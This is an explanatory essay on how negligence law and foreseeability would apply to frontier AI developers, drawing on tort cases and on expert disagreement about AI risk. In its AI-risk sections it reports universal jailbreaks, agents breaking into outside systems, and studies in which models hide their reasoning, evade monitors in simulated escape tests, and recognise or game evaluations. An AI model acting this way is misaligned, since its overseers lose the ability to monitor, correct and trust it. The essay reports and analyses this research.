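# Negligence, foreseeability and expert disagreement about the risks of advanced AI

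## What does negligence law ask, and where does foreseeability come in?

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people and companies pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. A defendant was careless if it failed to guard against a danger that a reasonable person in its position would have recognised. A negligence case therefore depends heavily on foreseeability, meaning what the defendant could have seen coming, given what people knew or could have discovered at the time. When the danger is technical, each side calls expert witnesses. Negligence law already covers frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), such a company owes reasonable care by default, without any special statute or contract, to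 everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

AI specialists disagree, though, about how dangerous these systems are and what would make them safer. A court cannot wait for them to agree before deciding whether the defendant should pay the claimant. How much their disagreement matters depends on which part of the claim it affects.

### The five elements

A negligence claim has five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives an example that shows how they fit together. A hospital lets an autonomous AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little or no human supervision) schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and he dies. Suppose his family sues the company that developed the agent.

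The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards people in his position, and that it breached this duty by failing to take that care. A general complaint of recklessness is not enough to show breach. As de Villiers explains in *Foreseeability Decoded* (2015), the claimant has to name a feasible precaution that the defendant left out. The family might name a confirmation step that prevents the agent from downgrading an urgent case until a doctor approves. To show factual cause, the family must then prove that the patient would have lived if the developer had built in that step. The patient's death meets the injury requirement. If a nurse had caught the error in time, there would be no claim, however careless the developer was, because risky conduct alone gives nobody a right to sue, as Choi points out in *Negligence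 Liability for AI Developers* (2024). The family has to prove that its case is more likely than not to be true.

The proximate cause requirement limits liability to harms of the kind that made the conduct risky. De Villiers gives the example of a driver who speeds and so reaches a spot just as a tree falls there. The accident would not have happened without the speeding, but speeding does not make trees more likely to fall, so the driver is not liable for the injury. Similarly, if the agent's error had left the heart patient waiting on a ward where the ceiling collapsed on him, the developer's carelessness would be a factual but not a proximate cause of his injuries.

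Foreseeability comes up three times in this analysis. In most states, the judge considers it when deciding whether there was a duty. The jury considers it at breach, when it asks how likely and how serious the danger would have looked to a reasonable developer beforehand, and again at proximate cause, when it asks whether the harm that happened was of the same general nature as the foreseeable harm. The jury considers a wider range of harms at breach than at proximate cause. At breach, de Villiers notes, it weighs every foreseeable risk that the precaution would have reduced, so it also counts the protection the confirmation step would have given stroke and trauma patients. At proximate cause, it considers only the heart patient's death.

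The usual shorthand for breach is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* in 1947. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss if the harm occurs. Omitting the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. If the precaution would only lower the probability from P to P′, the formula compares B with (P − P′) × L, the expected harm the precaution would prevent. Foreseeability matters because the formula uses values that a reasonable person could have estimated in advance. Experts on AI give very different estimates of P.

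### *Palsgraf*

American lawyers have argued about whether foreseeability belongs under duty or proximate cause since 1928, when New York's highest court decided *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* by four votes to three. Two railway guards were helping a man onto a moving train, one pulling and the other pushing, when he dropped a parcel about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over some scales along the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf. A jury found in her favour.

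In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Cardozo (1928) wrote for the majority and dismissed Palsgraf's complaint. He reasoned that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel but had not been negligent toward Palsgraf, because nothing about the parcel warned them of danger to someone standing well away from it. He wrote, "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." On this view, if the defendant was not negligent toward the plaintiff, the court does not reach the question of proximate cause.

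Judge Andrews, dissenting, argued that everyone owes a duty to the world at large not to endanger others unreasonably. In his view, a careless act wrongs anyone it in fact hurts, and the court must then decide how far along the chain of consequences the defendant is liable. He conceded that courts draw that line for reasons of convenience, public policy and rough justice: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He treated foreseeability as one consideration, along with how directly the act caused the harm and how distant the harm was in time and space. Palsgraf had stood perhaps twenty-five or thirty feet from the explosion, and Andrews could not say as a matter of law that her injury was too remote.

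Courts will face the same choice in AI cases. Companies offer many AI services free to the public, and Choi expects some downstream uses to injure people whom nobody could have had in mind at release. Some courts may follow Cardozo and hold that the developer owed those people no duty, while others may treat the question as one of proximate cause.

### Why the stage matters

Duty is a question of law, so the judge decides it. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before trial, and no jury hears what the experts think of the developer's precautions. Such a ruling also puts a whole category of claims outside negligence law. The jury normally decides breach and proximate cause, although a judge can decide them where reasonable people could not differ.

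Steenson (2023), in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, recounts a Texas case in which the judge settled a quarrel between experts at the duty stage. Someone assaulted and robbed a visitor to an apartment complex, and the visitor sued the owner for failing to make the place safe. The trial judge listened to opposing experts for two days and then ruled that the owner owed no duty. An appeal court reversed. In 2017 the Texas Supreme Court reversed again, because the visitor had offered no evidence about the burden of preventing such crimes. Justice Willett agreed with the result but was uneasy about the method: the judge had weighed much the same things that a jury weighs at breach. (He illustrated the Hand formula with the recall arithmetic from the film *Fight Club*, in which a carmaker compares the cost of a recall with the expected cost of settlements.)

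There is some evidence that whether judges or juries decide foreseeability has effects outside the courtroom. Edwards (2024), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test*, used differences in precedent between states to look for changes in accidental deaths, infant mortality and the number of tort cases. Accidental deaths and infant mortality rose where judges rather than juries decided foreseeability, while it made little difference whether courts placed foreseeability under duty or proximate cause. Many things besides tort law affect those two rates, so the finding deserves only moderate weight. The study does separate the question of who decides foreseeability from the question of which element it falls under. The *Palsgraf* debate tends to treat these as one question, although many states let juries decide foreseeability under either element.

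Most American courts still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Cardi (2011), in *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, reviewed case law from every American jurisdiction and found, in Abungu's summary, that very few courts leave it out and many call it the most important factor. Courts differ on what they ask about foreseeability. They divide almost equally among those that ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether harm to this claimant was, or whether the risk was, and those that refer to foreseeability in general. Most examine the particular injury closely. Others say they ask only whether the injury falls within a class of risk that the conduct created, but in checking this they tend to consider the particular facts anyway. Only a handful consistently use broad categories.

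The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the common law, has proposed solving this problem by removing foreseeability from duty altogether. Under § 7 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the volume adopted in 2010, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may make an exception for a class of cases, but only by stating a principle or policy that justifies it. The jury considers foreseeability when it decides whether the defendant breached the duty. Under this approach, a judge who wanted to shield AI developers from a class of claims would have to state such a justification, and could not simply call the harm unforeseeable.

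A Restatement is not binding in a state until its courts adopt it. According to Steenson, courts in Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska have adopted this approach to duty, and Wisconsin's courts reached a similar position earlier by following Andrews. The supreme courts of Delaware, Indiana and Kansas refused to adopt it, though the Kansas court left open whether it might later drop foreseeability from duty. Abungu counts Kentucky among the states that have made the change, but Steenson reads its decisions as confined, so far, to obvious hazards on land. The heart patient's family would therefore get past the duty stage in Arizona without any argument about foreseeability, but elsewhere they might lose the whole case on that issue.

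### How general a description?

Abungu, who wants courts to relax the test for AI agents, describes how the family might lose. The developer would argue that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning algorithms and this hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated that precise failure. This may well be true. The family would reply that anybody could have foreseen that an agent which decides who gets surgery may injure a patient by deciding wrongly, which is also true. Both sides are describing the same death, the developer in detail and the family in general terms. According to the law review article *Foreseeability Conventions*, critics have complained for more than a century that almost any consequence can be made to seem foreseeable or unforeseeable in this way.

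Telling judges to stay general does not solve the problem. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court instructed them to consider only the broad type of claimant and harm, leaving aside the facts of the occurrence. It then held that a shooting inside a neighbourhood bar is unforeseeable as a matter of law. Four years later the same court held that a bar owed no duty to a customer badly hurt in its parking lot at closing time, because the bar had no warning that a fight was imminent. Justice Goff dissented. He described the broad type of harm as injury from a fistfight at a bar's early-morning closing time, and so would have let a jury hear the case. Andrews had done something similar in *Palsgraf* when he took the explosion as given and asked only what would naturally follow from it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suspect that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems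 unfair or undesirable.

The courts' working rule for proximate cause is that the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the way it happens need not be. De Villiers illustrates this with a Pennsylvania case from 1891. The driver of a small industrial locomotive failed to keep a lookout, saw a passenger train too late, reversed his engine and jumped. The collision jolted the throttle open, and the empty engine ran backwards around its loop of track and hit the same train at a second crossing, this time injuring people. Nobody could have predicted this sequence, but the owner was still liable because the purpose of a lookout is to prevent collisions. Choi would apply the same rule to AI developers. If they should have foreseen the general nature of the harm, it would be no defense that the model's behavior was too unpredictable for them to foresee the details.

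The rule has a limit that is important for a new technology. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*, an English case of 1963, a worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of hot liquid sodium cyanide. A splash was an obvious danger, but instead the cover underwent a chemical reaction that no scientist then knew was possible, and the eruption burned people nearby. The employer was not held liable, even though burns from hot liquid were exactly the type of harm to be feared. De Villiers draws from such cases the principle that a defendant is not liable if scientists could not have predicted the link between the careless act and the injury, provided that the link was not just a variant of a known danger and that the defendant's ignorance was reasonable. An AI developer will want to compare its case to *Doughty*, while the claimant will want to compare it to the runaway locomotive. Experts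 may disagree in good faith about whether a failure is a new phenomenon or a variant of a familiar one.

### What experts can disagree about

Disagreement among experts can concern the hazard, the cause or the precaution. These are separate disputes, and they bear on different elements.

| Disagreement about | What experts might dispute in the hospital case | Elements affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Whether scheduling agents misrank urgent patients, how often, and with what results | Duty (in states where foreseeability counts there), breach, proximate cause |
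| Cause | Whether the delay killed this patient, or he would have died in surgery anyway | Factual cause |
| Precaution | Whether a doctor's confirmation would have caught the error, and at what cost | Breach, factual cause |

A dispute about hazard can affect the most parts of a negligence case. It can lead a judge to find that there was no duty. If the case survives, the parties will still disagree about the probability (P) and severity (L) of harm in the Hand formula, and about what kind of harm was foreseeable.

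Experts who disagree about cause may disagree about general causation, which is whether a product can cause this type of harm at all. With AI the answer will sometimes be obvious. Choi observes that if a fully autonomous car drives into a highway barrier, few will doubt that the autonomous driving caused the crash. Where there is real doubt, the claimant bears the burden of proof, so a jury that finds the experts equally persuasive must find against the claimant.

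Whether a precaution would have worked affects both whether omitting it was careless and whether the omission caused the harm. Suppose the developer's expert testifies that busy doctors approve whatever the agent proposes. If the jury believes this, leaving out the confirmation step was not careless and did not cause the death. There also isn't always an agreed standard of care to apply. Choi notes that "reasonable" care works less well as a test where opinion is deeply divided, and that long efforts to define reasonable practice in software development have produced rival camps and little evidence that any one approach is safer.

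People can agree on one of these matters and disagree on another. For example, two researchers may both take seriously the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer does not stop it in time, but disagree about whether a particular test would reveal it. Their disagreement is about precaution and is not evidence that the danger was unforeseeable. A developer who presented it as such evidence would be using an argument about breach to contest duty.

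## What do experts and AI developers say about the risks?

A court that asked in late 2026 what AI experts believe about risk would get a different answer for each type of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is the second in a series that grew out of a government summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, and they considered evidence published before December 2025. According to the report, there is now robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence for others consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

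### Injury to chatbot users

Researchers have little doubt that some people form unhealthy attachments to chatbots. OpenAI found signs of possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of the users active in a given week. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and 0.15% of 700 million is about a million people.

Experts disagree mostly about whether chatbots cause the harms associated with them. Some studies of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotionally engaging conversation, report more loneliness and less social contact among frequent users. Other research suggests that chatbots can encourage delusions in people who are already unwell. The samples are small, and long-term studies are lacking. Heavy use is correlated with emotional dependence, but that could be because dependent people use chatbots more. A developer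 sued over such harm would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, and would do better to argue that the claimant would have come to harm anyway.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Experts also disagree little about the hazard of cyberattacks. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The question matters for policy, but the answer would be of little use to a developer whose model had helped someone break into a particular hospital's network.

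Experts can still argue about how much the safeguards achieve. The UK government reported that testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, for one model, but several hours for a model of the next generation. They could still get past the protections of every system they tested. A developer would cite the increase in time to show that it took care, but a claimant could reply that the protections still failed and more was needed.

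With biological weapons, experts disagree more about the hazard itself. AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but an attacker also needs materials, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that still is. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that his company had seen concerning results in uplift trials, which test how much AI helps people with such work, and had blocked potential attempts at misuse.

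Anthropic's main precaution here is a set of classifiers, filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that these filters had not covered its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the disclosure, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If a lapse like this led to an injury, the claimant would not have to settle the general argument about how much AI helps attackers, because the company had already judged the filters worth having.

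### Loss of control

Experts disagree much more widely about loss of control, partly because of how the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. Experts' views on how likely such scenarios are still vary widely, according to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy. A negligence claim can rest on something much less drastic, such as a single agent that its developer did not stop in time. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems are closer to this, though Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that words like "rogue" attribute human motives to software and hide the real issues.

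The question is hard to settle by measurement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". She has investigated these incidents for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. There are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove, and she wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence.

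Experts discuss monitoring more than any other precaution. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning so that they can block a harmful step. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that this oversight was likely to erode unless someone intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported test results that supported the warning, and some of the decline was faster than its authors had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier models did. UK AISI's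 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. After December 2026, a developer that relied on a monitor alone to address this risk would have trouble showing that it had no reason to doubt the monitor.

### A low risk, for different reasons

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely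 to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably contain most of the harm. It listed several limitations, including that models may recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

In October 2026, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their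 review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

METR and Anthropic roughly agree about the present risk but disagree about how much Anthropic's precautions reduce it. In a negligence case, the reasons for a risk rating matter more than the rating itself. If a model is safe only because its abilities are limited, a stronger successor may not be safe. A later claimant could use METR's review to argue that Anthropic had been warned about its safeguards, even though METR endorsed its overall conclusion.

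METR reacted similarly to Anthropic's claims about the risk from automated research, which is that AI systems take over AI development and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The reviewers had much more access this time, but METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. An outside expert witness would therefore know less than the reviewers unless the court ordered Anthropic to hand over the material.

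### How likely is human extinction?

AI researchers disagree widely about the hazard itself. A 2023 survey of 2,778 of them included several versions of a question about it. In one version, which set no deadline, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which pulled the mean far above the median, so a lawyer who quotes only one of the two leaves out a good deal of information.

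The estimates depend somewhat on how the question is worded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% when the question set a limit of 100 years. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to figures cited in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Who is asked makes a bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard, who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. Their median answer was about 50%. In a separate forecasting tournament, the estimates of superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and specialists differed by a factor of about ten.

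Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' estimates. He doubts that the models' estimates are independent, since the models probably learned from published surveys, and he warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. A judge who asked a chatbot for the expert view would get an answer that understates how much experts disagree.

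Individual estimates are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Some of these figures are for extinction and others for a looser idea of "doom", and many have no date attached.

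### What developers have said

Claimants now quote the heads of AI companies in lawsuits. For example, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which several advocacy groups filed against five developers, quotes Amodei as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction, although lists of extinction estimates often include his figure.

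The complaint also quotes two statements by Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, that it dates to 2015. In one, he said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would be created in the meantime. In the other, a blog post published in February, months before OpenAI was founded, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The complaint also cites a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), which reportedly describes severe harms, including ones that "permanently destroy humanity".

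The complaint cites Altman's blog post directly, but takes his other remark, Amodei's 25% and the DeepMind phrase from news articles and a university web page. A court would want to see the originals, because context can change what a speaker has admitted. A prediction about the end of the world also shows only that the speaker had thought about catastrophe, and does not identify a precaution that the company left out. A less dramatic quotation in the same complaint, in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta acknowledges "safety concerns around AI misuse related to cybersecurity and biorisk", may be more useful to someone injured in a cyberattack.

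### The sceptics and the alarmed

The best sceptical argument is compatible with AI being capable, which this year's results in mathematics make hard to deny. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make it in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. In their view, organisations can also keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits, limited permissions and monitoring. They argue that a system that misread its instructions disastrously would have failed in smaller ways long before anyone trusted it with something important. They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model, for instance in the email filters that catch fraudulent messages. They have also argued that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no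 comparable past events or accepted theory to base them on. LeCun adds that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate.

More alarmed experts reply that nobody can count on those early failures to give warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems capable of "toppling states". In 2023, hundreds of prominent signatories declared that the risk of extinction from AI deserved global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the companies' race as a collective action problem, in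 which each developer can fear the result and still carry on because it believes others would build the technology anyway. The paper also asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. That is too strong if it means agreement about the size of the danger, since the paper reports that 38% of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave less.

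People on both sides nevertheless worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Kapoor was in the writing group. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%, was also a senior adviser. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any one of them, but it describes AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks as already happening. A developer sued over one of these harms could not use experts' disagreement about extinction to show that they dispute the hazard in the case.

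## How did courts decide what asbestos and tobacco makers should have foreseen?

Asbestos manufacturers, too, argued that the hazard experts had recognised was a different one. They accepted that scientists had long known asbestos was dangerous in textile mills, where the dust was thick, but said nobody had known it would harm the insulation workers who were suing them. Cigarette makers denied for decades that anyone had shown smoking caused cancer. Both industries eventually lost these arguments, but many of the injured had died by then.

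### A manufacturer has to know what an expert knows

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He testified that he blew the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day, and that his workmates believed it dissolved when it reached the lungs. In 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs. A year later they found mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest, and he died before his case came to trial. The manufacturers argued that the danger had not been foreseeable until about 1968, by which time he must already have been ill. The judges who decided the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) rejected this argument and upheld the verdict that his widow had won from a jury. (The Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Texas and some neighbouring states.)

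The evidence of what the manufacturers should have known came from published science. An English doctor described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924. Doctors reported cases among American insulation workers as early as 1934, and in 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories and urged precautions. Even the defendants' expert, Clark Cooper, agreed that it was common knowledge in the 1930s that asbestos dust caused asbestosis.

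The manufacturers had one helpful study. In a survey of insulation workers in eastern Navy shipyards, published in January 1946 (the court gives the year as 1945), Fleischer, Drinker and colleagues found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work "relatively safe". But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually cannot diagnose asbestosis until ten to twenty years or more after first exposure. The researchers also warned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases, and they recommended ventilation and respirators.

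In 1965 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union in the New York area. The court reprinted their X-ray results for 1,117 men, which show how misleading a survey of recent recruits could be.

| Years since first exposure | Men X-rayed | Share with abnormal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 346 | 10.4% |
| 10–19 | 379 | 44.1% |
| 20–29 | 77 | 72.8% |
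| 30–39 | 194 | 87.1% |
| 40 or more | 121 | 94.2% |

In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, and so did not excuse them even though the evidence about insulation work was arguably mixed between 1946 and 1965. An expert keeps up with the literature, so the companies could not plead ignorance of the early articles. A manufacturer also has to test its own product, and may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". None of the companies had tested how its insulation affected the people who installed it, or checked whether those workers were breathing more dust than the limit that a body of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947. After *Borel*, a manufacturer has a poor defence if it relies on a gap in the evidence that its own tests could have filled.

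The jury found four of the six manufacturers negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, which at the time defeated a negligence claim in Texas. His widow won under strict liability, which does not normally require proof that the defendant was careless. But the court treated the two kinds of liability as essentially similar when the complaint is about a missing warning, because a seller has to warn only of dangers it could reasonably foresee. Lawyers can therefore use the case in negligence claims.

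The judges in *Borel* held that the jury was entitled to find the danger foreseeable, but another jury might have found otherwise. In a later case, the Fifth Circuit refused to treat the ruling as establishing that all asbestos products are unreasonably dangerous.

### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Manufacturers in later cases offered "state-of-the-art" evidence that the science of the time could not have revealed the danger. New Jersey courts at first refused to consider it in strict liability claims over missing warnings. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), Justice Pashman of the state's Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that doctors had not recognised the danger to insulation workers before the 1960s, but still struck out the defence. He reasoned that strict liability depended on whether the product was safe, and that the manufacturers' ignorance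 did not make it safer.

Pashman gave practical reasons too. What scientists know at a given time depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so the defence could reward companies that had spent too little. He also doubted that juries could decide what was knowable in a particular year. Jurors would have to hear historians of science speculate about what a scientist could have found with the tests then available, and might then have to consider what scientists would have found if the industry had paid for more research.

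The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's permanent teeth had come in grey after her father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child. The court confined *Beshada* to its own facts and held that a drug maker must warn only of dangers it knew of or should have known of. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," it observed. But the ruling left claimants with an advantage, because manufacturers in strict liability cases would now have to prove that the information had been unavailable. Published science was not the only information that counted, since complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers could be enough to require a warning.

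*Feldman* also shows how a company's own letters can affect a dispute between experts. Feldman's expert thought that Lederle, which made Declomycin, should have begun investigating in 1956, when an article reported that drugs of Declomycin's family collected in the growing bones and teeth of mice. Lederle's expert replied that only controlled studies could have shown whether Declomycin stained permanent teeth, and that before 1962 the reports of stained teeth had concerned only cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses. In 1963 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin in particular. The jury found for the company.

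But Lederle had written to the FDA in November 1962 to propose a warning about stained teeth for all the drugs in the family. One of its managers later told Feldman's father that the company had "unquestionably demonstrated" the link by then. Lederle still sold Declomycin without a warning for about another year. The court ordered a new trial because no jury could reasonably find that Lederle did not know of the link during that year. The experts still disagreed about what science could have shown in 1960, but their disagreement no longer mattered for 1963.

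The California Supreme Court adopted the "known or knowable" test for strict liability in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, a shipyard electrician, had worked near people fitting and removing asbestos insulation. The court allowed the manufacturers to present state-of-the-art evidence. It required them to warn of any risk that they knew of or could have discovered, judged by the best science and medicine "generally recognized and prevailing" when they sold the product.

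The California Supreme Court then considered a hypothetical manufacturer whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings. Such a manufacturer might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape liability for negligence. Under strict liability, it would still be liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. The opinion left open how many scientists must know of a danger before the scientific community counts as knowing. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought that strict liability and negligence often differed little in practice, since under either one a claimant alleging a failure to warn must show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the risk.

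Claimants did not always win on the historical evidence. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a blog post critical of New Jersey's *Beshada* ruling, describes one case in which an asbestos claimant gave up the benefit of that ruling to seek punitive damages. The claimant used the history of the science to argue negligence, and the jury found for the manufacturer.

### The neighbours of an asbestos factory

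Unlike Borel, who handled the product, Arthur Margereson and June Hancock only lived near a factory, J.W. Roberts in the Armley district of Leeds. *Armley* (Budgen and Bridge, 2016) describes children playing marbles and hopscotch on the factory's loading bay, in streets where the dust "swirled like snowflakes". Both claimants developed mesothelioma decades later. The company argued that it could not have anticipated a disease that doctors had not yet named, and that it was responsible only for its workforce.

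The English courts rejected both arguments in *Margereson v. J.W. Roberts*, at trial in 1995 and on appeal in 1996. According to The Independent's *Asbestos victims win compensation battle*, the company claimed that it could not have known of the dangers before 1933, and Lord Justice Russell answered that "the true date was much earlier". The judges cited a 1930 Home Office report linking asbestos to bronchial disease. They required only that the company should have foreseen some lung injury, even if nobody could have foreseen mesothelioma. The trial judge in *Jeromson and Ors v Shell Tankers and Ors*, another mesothelioma case, likewise treated asbestosis as the known risk and asked whether there had been enough dust to make injury foreseeable.

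Asbestos cases often depended on how much dust the claimant was exposed to. *The defendant company was not negligent in exposing a child to asbestos*, a case note from the law firm Thompsons, describes a man who played on an asbestos waste tip as a boy. He lost in 2006 because nobody in the 1950s, when he played there, would have foreseen injury from such occasional and fairly light exposure. There was also no evidence that the company knew or should have known that children played on the tip.

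English judges have disagreed about very similar facts. In *Maguire v Harland & Wolff Plc*, the trial judge thought it "obvious" that a shipbuilder should have foreseen the danger to Mrs Maguire, whose husband brought asbestos dust home on his clothes in the early 1960s. Another judge had decided the opposite in a similar case in 1988, and the Court of Appeal eventually sided with the shipbuilder. An official threshold does not necessarily settle what was foreseeable either. In *Bussey v 00654701 Ltd*, the appeal judges held in 2018 that the trial judge was wrong to treat a government note on dust levels as a universal test of foreseeability. By then scientists had agreed for decades about what asbestos does, but judges still had to decide what a reasonable company would have made of the evidence in 1960 or 1968.

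### Keeping the question open

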